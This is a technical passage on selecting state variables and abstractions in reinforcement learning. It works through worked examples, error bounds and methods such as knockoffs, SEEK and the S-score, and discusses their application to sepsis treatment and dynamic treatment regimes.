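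The levels are ordered from the most cautious to the most aggressive in merging states. Planning algorithms, which compute a policy from a known model, work on the first four levels but can fail when the merged states share only their best action.

A sufficient state belongs to the most cautious level because it preserves the expected rewards and its own transitions, which is why it keeps x₁ in the sailing problem. This level has a computational advantage when the abstraction may only drop variables. Ma and colleagues point out that finding the smallest model-preserving abstraction of any kind is NP-hard, so no fast general method is known, whereas working backwards from the reward takes at most as many rounds as there are variables.

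Walsh and colleagues illustrate three of the levels with a grid world whose state has four variables: X, Y, Color and Counter. Besides moving, the agent can raise Color, for a penalty of 1 plus Color's current value, or raise Counter, for a fixed penalty of 1. Neither is ever worth doing. Preserving the optimal Q-value of every action requires X, Y and Color, because the penalty for raising Color depends on its current value. Preserving the best action and its value requires only X and Y, and preserving the best action alone requires only X.

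Dropping variables can make the state space much smaller. If Color and Counter each have 100 possible values, there are 10,000 combinations for every position in the grid. Keeping Color but not Counter leaves 100, and dropping both leaves one. Dropping Y as well shortens the description further, but a planning algorithm that uses only X then finds a suboptimal policy.

### A variable can be irrelevant to the policy and still necessary for learning it

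Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, show how this failure happens. They call a variable policy irrelevant in a given state if some optimal policy would take the same action there whatever the variable's value. Their smallest example has two variables, X and Y, each either 0 or 1, and two actions, which they draw as solid and dashed arrows. Y separates a good state from a poor one when X = 1:

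| State | Solid | Dashed |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0, either value of Y | Reward 0, go to the good state | Reward 1, go to the poor state |
| X = 1, good state | Reward 3, end | Reward 3, end |
| X = 1, poor state | Reward 0, end | Reward 1, end |

Rewards are not discounted, so from X = 0 the solid action leads to a total of 0 + 3 = 3, and the dashed action to at most 1 + 1 = 2. One optimal policy is therefore "solid when X = 0, dashed when X = 1". This policy doesn't depend on Y, so Y is policy irrelevant everywhere.

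Now suppose the agent learns without Y. The good and poor states become a single state with some value v. From X = 0, the solid action appears to be worth 0 + v and the dashed action 1 + v, so the agent learns to take the dashed action and earns 2 instead of 3. A policy over X alone could earn 3, but Q-learning with only X does not find it.

The sailing problem is even worse in this respect. An agent that runs Q-learning with only x₂ as input sees a reward that depends on the previous wind and the previous sail setting. The current action doesn't affect the current reward or the next wind, so both actions converge to the same Q-value and the agent learns nothing about how to sail, even though the best policy uses only x₂. A method that compares the total rewards of whole policies could still find that policy, and Walsh and colleagues similarly note that policy search may work where Q-learning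 fails.

Much of this difficulty comes from the timing of the reward. If the agent received a·x₂ immediately instead of seeing it as x₁ a minute later, x₂ alone would be a sufficient state. Two teams could therefore record the same task differently and correctly find different minimal sets of state variables.

To get a readable policy, it may be better to learn with more variables and remove some afterwards. In the sailing problem, an agent could learn from x₁ and x₂, and a simple policy with x₂ as its only input could then imitate it. Jong and Stone instead keep the full state available and let the agent ignore the irrelevant variables only while it carries out certain extended actions, called options. The agent learns when to use an option just as it does for any other action, so it can avoid options that ignore too much.

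Removing every variable that the policy doesn't use also removes material for explanations. In the example of Jong and Stone, X = 0 is enough to choose the solid action. But the reason for choosing it is that it leads to the good state, and nobody can describe that state without Y. The grid world of Walsh and colleagues shows how the variables depend on the question:

| Question about a state | Variables needed |
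|---|---|
| What should the agent do? | X |
| How well will it do from here? | X, Y |
| How much worse would each other action be? | X, Y, Color |

If a doctor asks why a policy recommends one drug over another, the shortest list of inputs that reproduces the recommendation may not contain the answer.

Whether a variable is relevant can also depend on the state. Jong and Stone tested this in a standard task where a taxi drives around a five-by-five grid, picks up a passenger at one of four places and takes them to another. Before the pickup, the destination doesn't affect where the taxi should drive, although it does affect how long the whole job will take. After the pickup, the destination matters everywhere except in four squares at the bottom of the grid, where driving north is always an optimal move. A single list of selected variables therefore has to include the destination, but a policy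 with separate parts for before and after the pickup could leave it out of the first part.

Looking at one trained policy is not a reliable way to find irrelevant variables. In the example with X and Y, both actions are worth exactly 3 in the good state, but in one run Q-learning estimated them at 3.00 and 2.60. Anyone who took these estimates at face value would see a clear preference for one action in the good state and the other in the poor state, and would conclude that Y matters. Jong and Stone expect this to be common in practice, because many tasks have several optimal policies and most algorithms look for just one.

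### Merging states that are nearly alike

Exact agreement is rare in tasks with measured quantities. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore allow an abstraction to merge two states if their optimal Q-values differ by at most ε for every action. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and prove that the best policy for the merged problem loses at most

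2ε / (1 − γ)²

in value from any starting state, compared with the best policy for the original problem.

The proof has three steps. Merging shifts each Q-value by at most ε/(1 − γ), because errors add up over future steps. The action that looks best after merging can then be worse than the best action by up to twice that amount, since one Q-value may be too high and the other too low. The agent may make such a mistake at every step, which multiplies the bound by another 1/(1 − γ).

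With ε = 0 the loss is zero, in line with the exact theory. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.2/0.0001 = 2,000. But rewards of at most 1 cannot add up to more than 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so no policy could lose more than 100 anyway. Here the bound gives no information at all. It becomes informative only when ε is below (1 − γ)/2:

| γ | Highest possible value | Bound for ε = 0.1 | ε must be below |
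|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 80 | 0.025 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2,000 | 0.005 |

With γ = 0.99, Q-values can be as high as 100, and guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 would require an ε of 0.00005. Estimating Q-values that precisely from data seems unrealistic.

Abel and colleagues also give a bound for merging states whose rewards and transition probabilities differ by at most ε. This condition is easier to check because it does not require solving the task first, but the bound is far looser and grows with the number of states. For 500 states, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 99 million.

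These are worst-case bounds, so an abstraction can be good even when its bound is too loose to be useful. For example, two states can have very different Q-values but the same best action, and merging them may not reduce the return at all. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) uses ε to choose among concepts with names that people understand, and describes the factor 1/(1 − γ)² as standard and a tighter bound as difficult to obtain. Comparing ε may still be a sensible way to rank two candidate sets of variables, but for most tasks with a long horizon the formula is weak evidence that the chosen set is safe.

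### Variables that actions cannot influence

A tempting shortcut is to drop every variable that the agent cannot affect. Researchers call such variables exogenous. Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, split the state into an exogenous part x and an endogenous part e, where

P(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = P(x′ | x) · P(e′ | e, x, a).

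The next x depends only on the current x. The next e can depend on everything, including x, so an exogenous variable may still matter for the choice of action.

A reservoir operator needs to know the natural inflow despite having no influence on it. Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, model this simple case as l′ = l + q − a, where l is the current water level, l′ is the next level, q is the inflow and a is the amount released. If the reservoir has a capacity of 100 units and the level is 90, an inflow of 20 requires a release of at least 10 to prevent an overflow, while an inflow of 5 requires none. A policy without q would have to treat both cases alike. Similarly, a small investor cannot move share prices but should consider them before buying.

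Whether an agent can influence a variable does not determine whether its policy needs that variable. In the sailing problem, the wind and the water temperature are both exogenous, but the best action depends only on the wind. Progress is the only variable the agent controls, and the best policy ignores it.

What an agent can often discard is the exogenous part of the reward. Dietterich and colleagues give the example of a mobile phone network, where the reward is minus the number of users with low bandwidth. Much of it depends on how many people happen to be using their phones, which makes the effect of any adjustment hard to see. Suppose the reward is the sum of one term that depends only on x and another that depends on e, x and a. The optimal value then splits in the same way:

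V(e, x) = V_exo(x) + V_end(e, x).

No policy can change V_exo, so any policy that is optimal for the endogenous reward is optimal for the whole problem. Learning from the endogenous reward alone is usually easier because it fluctuates less than the full reward. It can be harder when the endogenous and exogenous parts tend to offset each other so strongly that their sum fluctuates less than the endogenous part. x is still an argument of V_end, so splitting the reward simplifies it but does not necessarily shorten the policy's list of inputs.

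Exogenous variables can even be the main thing an agent has to learn about. Maran and colleagues assume that the agent already knows how its actions change the controllable part of the state, as the reservoir operator does, so it only has to learn how the exogenous part behaves. It can learn this without experimenting, because the rain falls in the same way whatever the operator does. They prove a bound on the reward lost during learning whose main term does not grow with the number of controllable states or actions, apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 water levels and 10 possible releases, that term is about √1,000, or 32, times smaller than in the bound for a standard algorithm they compare against.

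Researchers define "exogenous" differently, so it is risky to drop a variable just because a paper calls it exogenous. In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022), exogenous variables have no effect on the reward or on the endogenous variables, so the endogenous variables form a sufficient state and a policy can ignore the rest. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the word for a part of the state that is drawn at random at every step, independently of the state and action. The wind in the sailing problem fits this second definition, and a policy that ignored it would fail.

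## Selecting state variables from data

The definition of a sufficient state depends on probabilities that people rarely know. Someone who runs a hospital ward or a reservoir usually has only a file of recorded transitions and has to estimate from it which variables to keep. With limited data, they can drop a variable that matters or keep one that seemed to matter only by chance.

### Scores from regression trees

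Fonteneau and colleagues start from fitted Q iteration with ensembles of regression trees. At each node, a tree compares one input with a threshold, such as a speed of 1.2, and sends each transition down the left or right branch accordingly. A useful split groups transitions with similar Q-values, which lowers the variance within the groups. If node ν holds |ν| transitions whose target values have variance v(ν), and its branches lead to nodes ν_L and ν_R, the split reduces the variance by

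Δ(ν) = v(ν) − (|ν_L| / |ν|) · v(ν_L) − (|ν_R| / |ν|) · v(ν_R).

The score of a variable xᵢ is its share of the total reduction:

S(xᵢ) = (sum of |ν| · Δ(ν) over nodes that split on xᵢ) / (sum of |ν| · Δ(ν) over all nodes).

Both sums run over every tree in every Q-function the algorithm fitted, from Q₁ onwards. The user keeps the m variables with the highest scores, deletes the rest from the recorded transitions, and runs fitted Q iteration again.

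For example, suppose a node holds four transitions with targets 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the variance is 0.25. A split on speed that separates the zeros from the ones removes all the variance and adds 4 × 0.25 = 1 to speed's total. A split on a random number might, by chance, separate one of the ones from the other three transitions, which reduces the variance by 0.083 and adds 0.33 to the random number's total. No split can increase the variance, so chance splits can raise an irrelevant variable's total but never lower it.

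Fonteneau and colleagues tested the scores on the car on the hill, adding up to three dummy variables, each a fresh random number between 0 and 1 at every step. These are some of their results:

| Transitions | Dummies | Position | Speed | Scores of the dummies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.35 | – |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.12, 0.06 |
| 5,000 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.07, 0.07, 0.09 |
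| 10,000 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.06 |
| 20,000 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.08, 0.08, 0.07 |

(The scores in each row add up to less than 1, presumably because the trees also split on the action.)

Position and speed had the two highest scores in every setting, but sometimes only narrowly. With two dummies and 5,000 transitions, position scored 0.16 and one dummy scored 0.12. More data did not reliably widen the gap. The combined share of three dummies was 0.23 with 5,000 transitions, 0.16 with 10,000 and 0.23 again with 20,000.

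Anyone who didn't already know that two variables were real would have to decide where to cut the ranking. *Variable Selection with ABC Bayesian Forests* (2018) describes a similar problem with another common tree-based score, the increase in prediction error after shuffling a variable's values. That score has an arbitrary scale, so any cut-off is ad hoc. Huynh-Thu, Wehenkel and Geurts (2008), in *Exploiting tree-based variable importances to selectively identify relevant variables*, propose a cut-off based on permutation tests, which use shuffled data to estimate what scores can arise by chance. They also found that the classical estimate of the proportion of false selections, which works when each variable is scored separately, works less well for trees, where variables compete for splits.

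Fonteneau and colleagues report scores but no return for a policy that uses only the selected variables. The experiment therefore shows that the scoring works on this problem, but not how well the simpler policy performs. They expected performance to be harder to check on clinical data, where nobody has an accurate model of the patient, and thought doctors would probably reject a treatment rule that was simpler but significantly worse for patients' health.

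The score also reflects a variable's effect on Q-values, not on the choice of action. Past progress would therefore score highly in the sailing problem, even though the best policy never uses it.

### Selecting before learning

Scores from a Q-function are only as good as the Q-function, which the algorithm has to learn from all the variables. Castelletti and colleagues instead select variables before learning a policy. Their program works backwards from the reward, as in the sailing problem, solving one prediction task for the reward and one for each state variable it selects.

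For each prediction, the program ranks the candidates with a tree-based score much like the one above, but adds only the best one. It then fits a model with the variables selected so far and ranks all the candidates again by how well they explain the remaining error. This keeps out redundant variables. If two thermometers give nearly the same reading, the second explains little of the remaining error once the first is in the model. The program moves on to the next prediction when the best candidate is already in the set or when the model's accuracy barely improves.

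One of their tests used TiltOne, a two-wheeled robot that has to balance upright. The program could choose from seven measurements, the last five motor commands and the current command. Using 1,000 recorded transitions, it kept only the tilt angle, the current command and the previous command. It left out the angular rate and the forward speed, which engineers normally use for this kind of task. Its choice of the previous command suggests that a command still affects the tilt one step later, presumably because of delays in the sensors and motors.

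With 100 transitions, fitted Q iteration learned to balance the robot only when it used the selected variables. With enough transitions, it learned good policies from the selected variables, the engineers' usual variables and the full set. Selecting variables therefore reduced the data needed but probably made little difference to the best policy the robot could learn.

The other test was a simulation of Tono Dam in Japan, which can release water from different depths. The operator tries to match the temperature of the released water to that of the inflow. The program selected 6 of the 19 state variables. Castelletti and colleagues also asked an expert to choose variables for the same task, and the expert chose 6, including 4 of the program's. On four years of weather data not used in training, the policy with the program's variables had an average reward of −1.34, compared with −1.75 for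 the policy with the expert's. This is encouraging, but the comparison involves only one expert, and Castelletti and colleagues give no result for a policy with all 19 variables.

The dam example also shows why a selected variable should not be treated as a cause. The outside influences that the program selected to predict the reward included one whose symbol suggests the ammonium content of a river. Ammonium has no obvious effect on water temperature, so it may have stood in for something that varies with it, such as the season.

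### Penalties that set weights to zero

Another way to select inputs is to penalize the learner for using them. *Regularization and Feature Selection in Least-Squares Temporal Difference Learning* (Kolter and Ng, 2009) does this for value functions that are weighted sums of features, V(s) ≈ w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s). Temporal-difference learning adjusts the weights until the value of each state matches, as closely as the features allow, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Kolter and Ng add an L1 penalty, which is β times the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

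This penalty removes features completely, as a case with one feature shows. Suppose that the best weight without a penalty is c, and the learner now minimises

½(u − c)² + β|u|.

With β = 0.3, a feature with c = 0.8 gets a weight of 0.5, and a feature with c = 0.2 gets a weight of exactly 0. Under the older alternative, an L2 penalty of ½βu², the weights would be 0.62 and 0.15. The L2 penalty shrinks both weights but sets neither to zero, so both features would stay in the model.

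In reinforcement learning, the target includes the value of the next state, which changes whenever the weights change, so the problem is no longer one of minimising a single function. Kolter and Ng's algorithm, LARS-TD, starts with every weight at zero and a penalty just large enough to keep them there. As it lowers the penalty, it activates each feature when the feature's correlation with the remaining error reaches the current penalty, and it drops any feature whose weight returns to zero. The algorithm can fail to find a solution when the recorded states come from a policy other than the one it evaluates, though Kolter and Ng say they never found this to be a problem in practice.

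In a chain of 20 states, with rewards at both ends, they gave the learner six useful features and up to 4,000 features of pure noise. With many noise features, the learner found much better policies with the L1 penalty than with the L2 penalty, and needed far less data. They also tried the mountain car, a task similar to the car on the hill, with 1,365 features. All but one of these were Gaussian bumps on grids of five sizes, from 2 × 2 to 32 × 32, covering the plane of positions and speeds. From at most 500 transitions, the L1 version found a policy that got the car up the hill in all 20 trials, and the L2 version in none.

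This is feature selection, and it doesn't necessarily remove any state variables. Every bump depends on both position and speed, so a policy that keeps even one bump still uses both variables. To remove a variable, the learner would have to remove every feature that uses it.

### Information about future rewards

Tree scores and L1 penalties both depend on a particular kind of model. Filter methods score variables without one, often using mutual information. The mutual information between two quantities is the average reduction in uncertainty about one from learning the other. It is zero only if they are independent, so it can detect relationships that correlation misses. Conditional mutual information is this average reduction when a third quantity is already known.

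In *New Feature Selection Method for Reinforcement Learning*, Hachiya and Sugiyama (2010) select variables by the conditional mutual information between states and returns, and test the method on simulated robot navigation. Returns can reveal the delayed effect of the wind in the sailing problem. If the recorded agent set the sail at random, the wind has no correlation with the return, because a strong wind is as likely to push the boat backwards as forwards. But the return varies more in a strong wind than in a calm, so the mutual information between wind and return is positive, while for the water temperature it is zero.

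The wind could still be hard to detect. With a discount factor of 0.95, the later winds together contribute about nine times as much variance to the return as the present wind. Returns also depend on how the recorded agent behaved. If it had always kept the sail down, the wind would not have affected its progress, and no method using its returns could have found that the wind mattered.

Beraha, Metelli and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Selection via Mutual Information*, give a guarantee for ordinary prediction problems. Let A be a set of variables to drop, and let I be the conditional mutual information between the target and A, given the remaining variables. If the target lies between −B and B, the lowest possible mean squared error without A is at most

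σ² + 2B² · I,

where σ² is the error that no predictor can avoid. With B = 1 and I = 0.01, dropping A adds at most 0.02. Each round of fitted Q iteration is also a prediction problem, but its targets can be large. If Q-values can reach 100, I would have to be below 0.00005 to guarantee an added error of less than 1, which is hard to establish from a limited amount of data.

The guarantee also assumes a predictor that can learn any function. Beraha and colleagues give an example with two variables, Z and e^Z, and a target that is a weighted sum of both. Each variable determines the other, so dropping either loses no information, but a linear model needs both. Dropping e^Z can also make a policy harder for a person to read, because the policy has one fewer input but its rule has to include the exponential.

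### Knockoffs and the SEEK algorithm

With a ranking or a penalty alone, users don't know how many variables were selected by chance. Knockoffs are a way to control this. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a state variable, generated without using the reward, that has the same statistical relationships with the other variables as the original. More exactly, swapping any set of variables with their knockoffs doesn't change the joint distribution of all the variables and knockoffs.

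The dummy variables of Fonteneau and colleagues also show how much importance noise can be assigned, but they are unrelated to the other state variables. An irrelevant variable that is correlated with a relevant one will usually be assigned more importance than a dummy. Its knockoff is also correlated with the relevant variable, so it is a fairer comparison.

The analyst trains a model on the originals and the knockoffs together and computes the difference Wⱼ between the importance of variable j and that of its knockoff. For an irrelevant variable, Wⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of variables with Wⱼ ≤ −t is therefore an estimate of how many irrelevant ones have Wⱼ ≥ t. The method uses the smallest threshold t that satisfies

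(number with Wⱼ ≤ −t) ≤ q · (number with Wⱼ ≥ t),

where q is the proportion of false selections that the user is prepared to accept. Suppose ten variables have differences of 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 2, 1, −1, −2 and −3, and q is 0.2. At t = 2, two variables lie on the negative side and six on the positive side, and 2 is more than 0.2 × 6. At t = 3, the numbers are one and five, so the condition holds and the method selects the five variables with the largest differences.

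Standard knockoffs assume independent observations, but recorded transitions are not independent. Twenty successive measurements of one patient contain much less evidence than one measurement from each of twenty patients, and two slowly drifting quantities can easily move together for a while by coincidence. Treating the measurements as independent will therefore overstate the evidence.

SEEK, the algorithm of Ma and colleagues, deals with this by splitting the data. With K = 3, one subset holds steps 0, 3, 6 and so on from each recording, the next holds steps 1, 4, 7 and so on, and the last holds the rest. Any two steps from the same recording are then at least K apart within a subset. If the influence of the past fades quickly enough, they are nearly independent. SEEK then does the following:

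1. In each subset, it uses knockoffs to select the variables that predict the reward.
2. It takes the next value of each selected variable as a new target and uses knockoffs again to select the variables that predict it.
3. It repeats step 2 for newly selected variables and stops when a round adds none.
4. It keeps the variables that it selected in at least a certain proportion of the subsets, usually half.

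The program generates the knockoffs separately for each action. Otherwise a variable might appear to affect the reward only because the recorded agent used it to choose actions.

Castelletti and colleagues had used the same recursion twelve years earlier. Ma and colleagues add control over errors, which matters because errors can spread. If the first round selects an irrelevant variable, that variable becomes a target in the next round, which then selects whatever predicts it. Missing a variable can also mean missing all the variables that act through it. They prove that, under certain conditions, the probability of either error approaches zero as the data grow and q shrinks. One condition is that recorded behaviour follows a fixed rule based on the current state, which may not be true of doctors whose practice changes over the years.

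SEEK was tested on the cart-pole and on a lunar lander, which have four and eight real state variables, with noise variables added to bring the total to between 600 and 1,000. It found all the real variables, and its false selections were zero to two decimal places. Selection by immediate reward found only one of the lander's eight variables, and a method that combines an L1 penalty with fitted Q iteration found three.

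When the noise variables drifted slowly, dropping them raised the return by 96 to 130 on the cart-pole, where policies with the full state scored only about 10 to 15, and by 405 to 435 on the lander. Ernst and colleagues had found that ten noise variables hardly affected tree ensembles, but that robustness evidently does not extend to the neural networks used here, which received hundreds of noise variables. As described, the added variables were unrelated to the real ones, so these tests do not cover the harder case of irrelevant variables that correlate with relevant ones.

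### Three measurements for treating sepsis

Ma and colleagues also applied SEEK to sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. They used records of intensive care patients at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, with 47 variables per patient. Each of the 25 possible actions combines one of five doses of intravenous fluid with one of five doses of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. The reward is the inverse of the SOFA score, which measures how severely a patient's organs are failing.

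| Selection method | Variables | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|
| SEEK | 3 | 0.31 |
| Variables that predict the immediate reward | 2 | −0.01 |
| L1 penalty with fitted Q iteration | 3 | −1.26 |
| Variables that predict the reward or the next state | 45 | −1.96 |
| Random forest without knockoffs | 46 | −2.16 |
| None | 47 | −2.34 |
| None, but an autoencoder compresses the state | 47 | −12.01 |

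Two of SEEK's three variables are urine output over the last four hours and total urine output. Ma and colleagues point out that Komorowski and colleagues also highlighted these two in an earlier ranking of the variables. The agreement is reassuring, but it depends partly on the reward. The SOFA score counts low urine output as a sign of kidney failure, so a method that starts with variables that predict the score was likely to find it. A different measure of the patient's health might have led to a different list.

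The estimated returns need more caution than the list. No patient received treatment from any of these policies. Ma and colleagues estimated what would have happened with fitted Q-evaluation, which works like fitted Q iteration except that the target uses the action the policy would choose in the next state, instead of the best one:

r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′)).

If a policy recommends a dose that doctors almost never gave to similar patients, the records contain little evidence about the result, and the estimate depends on how the fitted model extrapolates. Doctors also see things that aren't in the records. If they gave the highest doses to patients who looked especially ill, those doses will appear harmful in the data even if they helped.

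SOFA scores are never negative, so no policy can have a negative return if "inverse" means one divided by the score, or a positive return if it means minus the score. The table contains both positive and negative returns, so either Ma and colleagues shifted the rewards in some way or some of the estimates are impossible. They also give no margins of error, so it is unclear whether the difference between 0.31 and −0.01 is meaningful. The table is reasonable evidence that the learner did poorly when given all 47 variables, but it is weak evidence that a three-variable policy would be good for patients.

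### Selection inside a neural network

All of these methods can select the inputs before a separate learner trains the policy. A neural network can also select its own inputs during training. One way is to multiply each state variable sᵢ by a gate zᵢ between 0 and 1 and add a penalty of λ Σᵢ zᵢ to the training objective. The gates form an input mask that removes variables whose gates reach zero.

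The other common design makes the input layer itself sparse. It puts a single penalty on all the weights that leave an input,

λ · Σᵢ √(w₁ᵢ² + w₂ᵢ² + … + w_hᵢ²),

where w_jᵢ is the weight from input i to unit j of the first layer. This tends to set all the weights of an input to zero together. Penalising each weight separately has a different effect. With 47 inputs and 100 units, the first layer has 4,700 weights. If 90% of them are zero, 470 remain, an average of ten for every input, so the network may still use all 47 variables. A report that a network is "90% sparse" therefore gives a reader no information about how many inputs the policy has.

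An input with a small gate can still be important, because a gate of 0.01 followed by a weight of 100 has the same effect as a gate of 1 followed by a weight of 1. A reader can rely on a mask only if the gates for the excluded variables are exactly zero, or if something limits the size of the weights.

Reinforcement learning adds the problem that a variable may be discarded before it becomes useful. An agent that has not yet reached a locked door gains nothing from knowing whether it carries the key, so the penalty may close the gate for that variable. The agent may then never learn to open the door. Selecting variables from a fixed set of transitions avoids this problem, provided that the set already covers the important situations.

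### When variables carry the same information

Correlated variables cause problems for all these methods, though in different ways. Suppose a patient's state contains two blood pressure readings from different devices that differ only by small measurement errors, and the best treatment depends on blood pressure.

When two blood pressure readings are highly correlated, an L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the other. The choice depends on chance variation in the sample, so another sample of similar patients may reverse it. A tree ensemble is more likely to split the importance score between them. If one reading would score 0.30 alone, the two might score 0.15 each and rank below heart rate, at 0.20. A user who kept only the top variable would then lose blood pressure, even though it matters more than heart rate.

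Knockoffs can fail here as well. If the two readings were identical, swapping one with its knockoff would have to leave two identical readings, so the knockoff would have to equal the original. Each reading would then have the same importance as its knockoff, and the method would select neither reading. With nearly identical readings, the method can still work but needs much more data. A majority vote may not help. If three readings are interchangeable and one is selected at random on each subset of the data, each gets about a third of the votes, and SEEK drops all three when it requires half the votes.

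An agent can usually use either of two equivalent readings, but a reader who sees only one of them listed may wrongly conclude that the other is irrelevant. In the sepsis study, SEEK and the L1 method each selected three variables and had none in common. Their different assumptions may explain this, since the L1 method requires a linear model, but someone who saw only one list would have no reason to suspect that a different set could be selected. Repeating the selection on resampled data would show how often each variable appears. Grouping interchangeable variables, for example as "one of these two blood pressure readings", would make the list more accurate.

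Even a stable list of variables does not explain how the policy uses them. The sepsis policy takes three measurements familiar to doctors, but a neural network turns them into one of 25 treatments. If each measurement had ten levels, a complete table of the policy's recommendations would have 1,000 entries, compared with 10⁴⁷ for 47 variables. A doctor could look up any patient in the shorter table and check whether the dose seemed sensible. However, the table would not explain why the dose changes between entries, and 1,000 entries are far too many to remember.

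## Selecting the variables that change the best treatment

Statisticians who study medical decisions have developed selection methods that show whether a variable changes which treatment is best. SEEK and the tree-based scores of Fonteneau and colleagues do not show this.

A dynamic treatment regime is a sequence of decision rules, one for each stage of treatment. Each rule sets the next treatment based on the patient's history so far. For depression, the first rule might determine the initial drug based on the patient's symptoms, and the second might determine a follow-up drug based on the response to the first. In reinforcement learning terms, the regime is the policy, the history is the state, the treatment is the action, and the reward depends on the patient's health.

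Gao, Liu and Zeng (2025) note in *Asymptotic Inference for Multi-Stage Stationary Treatment Policy with Variable Selection* that rules with few inputs are convenient for clinicians and reduce the cost of collecting biomarkers at routine visits. Experts typically pick the variables by hand, but Biernot and Moodie (2010) point out in *A Comparison of Variable Selection Approaches for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* that the resulting rule may be far from the best rule that uses all the variables.

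### Predicting the outcome and choosing the treatment

Gunter, Zhu and Murphy distinguish predictive variables, which help estimate the outcome, from prescriptive variables, which help choose the treatment. A prescriptive variable must have a qualitative interaction with treatment, meaning that the best treatment depends on the variable's value. In the sailing problem, the wind is prescriptive, while past progress is only predictive.

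Consider an invented trial of two treatments for depression. Half of the patients have a job and half have insomnia, independently of each other, and a coin toss decides each patient's treatment. These are the average improvements:

| Patient | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Better treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No job, sleeps well | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| No job, insomnia | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Job, sleeps well | 15 | 14 | 1 |
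| Job, insomnia | 13 | 14 | 2 |

Having a job adds 10 points under both treatments, so it never affects the choice. Insomnia lowers the result of treatment 1 by 2 points and leaves treatment 2 unchanged, enough to reverse the choice. Giving every patient the same treatment produces an average improvement of 9, and choosing according to whether the patient has insomnia raises it to 9.5.

An ordinary regression favours the job. If each variable, including the treatment, is coded as +1 or −1, the table is equivalent to

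improvement = 9 + 5 · job − 0.5 · insomnia − 0.5 · insomnia · treatment.

The job accounts for 98% of the variation between these averages. With an L1 penalty of 0.6, the regression keeps the job with a weight of 4.4 and sets both insomnia terms to zero. The model predicts improvement well but is useless for choosing a treatment. A smaller penalty would keep insomnia, but in a real trial with dozens of measurements it would also keep many irrelevant ones.

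Looking only for interactions isn't enough either, because a variable can interact with treatment without changing which treatment is best (Bondell, 2020, *Variable Selection for Decision-Making in Individualised Treatments*). Suppose another variable raised the result of treatment 1 from 5 to 9 and left treatment 2 at 4. The interaction would be large, since the advantage of treatment 1 would grow from 1 point to 5, but treatment 1 would still be the better choice for everyone.

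### The S-score

Gunter, Zhu and Murphy proposed two ways to rank variables by their effect on the decision, first in 2007 and then in *Variable selection for qualitative interactions*. They tried them on simulated data and on a randomised trial of treatments for depression. Fan, Lu and Song (2014), in *Sequential Advantage Selection for Optimal Treatment Regimes*, restate one of these rankings, the S-score, as

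S_j = sum over patients i of [max over a of Ê(Y | x_ij, a) − Ê(Y | x_ij, â)].

Here Y is the outcome, x_ij is the value of variable j for patient i, and Ê is an average estimated from the trial. The treatment â is the one that does best when everybody receives the same treatment. Each term is therefore the amount patient i would gain if the doctor chose the treatment based on variable j, which is zero if â is still the best treatment for that patient.

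Suppose only 30% of the patients in the invented trial have insomnia. Treatment 1 is now better overall, by 0.4 points. Knowing about insomnia changes the choice for 30% of patients and gains each of them 1 point, so the score per patient is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. The job variable scores zero, however well it predicts improvement.

The score combines the share of patients whose treatment changes with the size of their gain. A variable that changed the choice for only 3% of patients but gained each of them 10 points would also score 0.3. To a doctor these are very different findings, so a ranking is easier to interpret if it lists the share and the gain separately.

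Biernot and Moodie compared the S-score with reducts, a computer science tool for finding small sets of variables that preserve the distinctions in the full data. Reducts seemed likely to handle correlated variables better but had several undesirable properties. The S-score did better, though they wrote that it also had "some disappointing qualities".

Fan and colleagues point out that when there are very many variables, correlations among them give nonzero scores to variables that have no qualitative interaction with treatment, so the method tends to select too many. Chance can also give such variables nonzero scores. If treatment 1 is better by 0.4 points for everyone, and an irrelevant measurement has an estimated interaction of 0.3 points per standard deviation, treatment 2 will appear better for about 9% of patients.

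The method's other weakness is that it scores each variable alone. Two nearly identical blood pressure readings would both rank highly, although the second adds almost nothing to the first. Conversely, a variable that matters only in combination with another may score close to zero.

Fan and colleagues therefore add variables one at a time, each time choosing the one with the largest gain over the best rule based on the variables already selected. They stop when the next variable would contribute less than 1% of the total gain so far. That total includes the gain from giving everyone the better treatment rather than a random one, which is 0.2 in the example with 30% insomnia. Insomnia then adds 0.3, or 60% of the new total of 0.5. If the next two variables added 0.05 and 0.004, they would keep the first and reject the second, which contributes only 0.7% of the total.

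This handles the duplicate blood pressure reading but can still miss some combinations. Suppose treatment 1 is better for patients who have exactly one of two gene variants, and treatment 2 is better by the same amount for everyone else. If half of patients have each variant, and the variants occur independently, knowing only one of them doesn't improve the choice of treatment. The search therefore never adds either one, and so never tests them together.

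*Variable Selection for Qualitative Interactions in Personalized Medicine* (Gunter, Zhu and Murphy, 2011) presents a method that controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of selecting even one variable by mistake. This is a stricter criterion than the proportion of false selections, which knockoffs control, and it suits a setting where doctors may act on every selected variable.

### Penalties on the treatment rule

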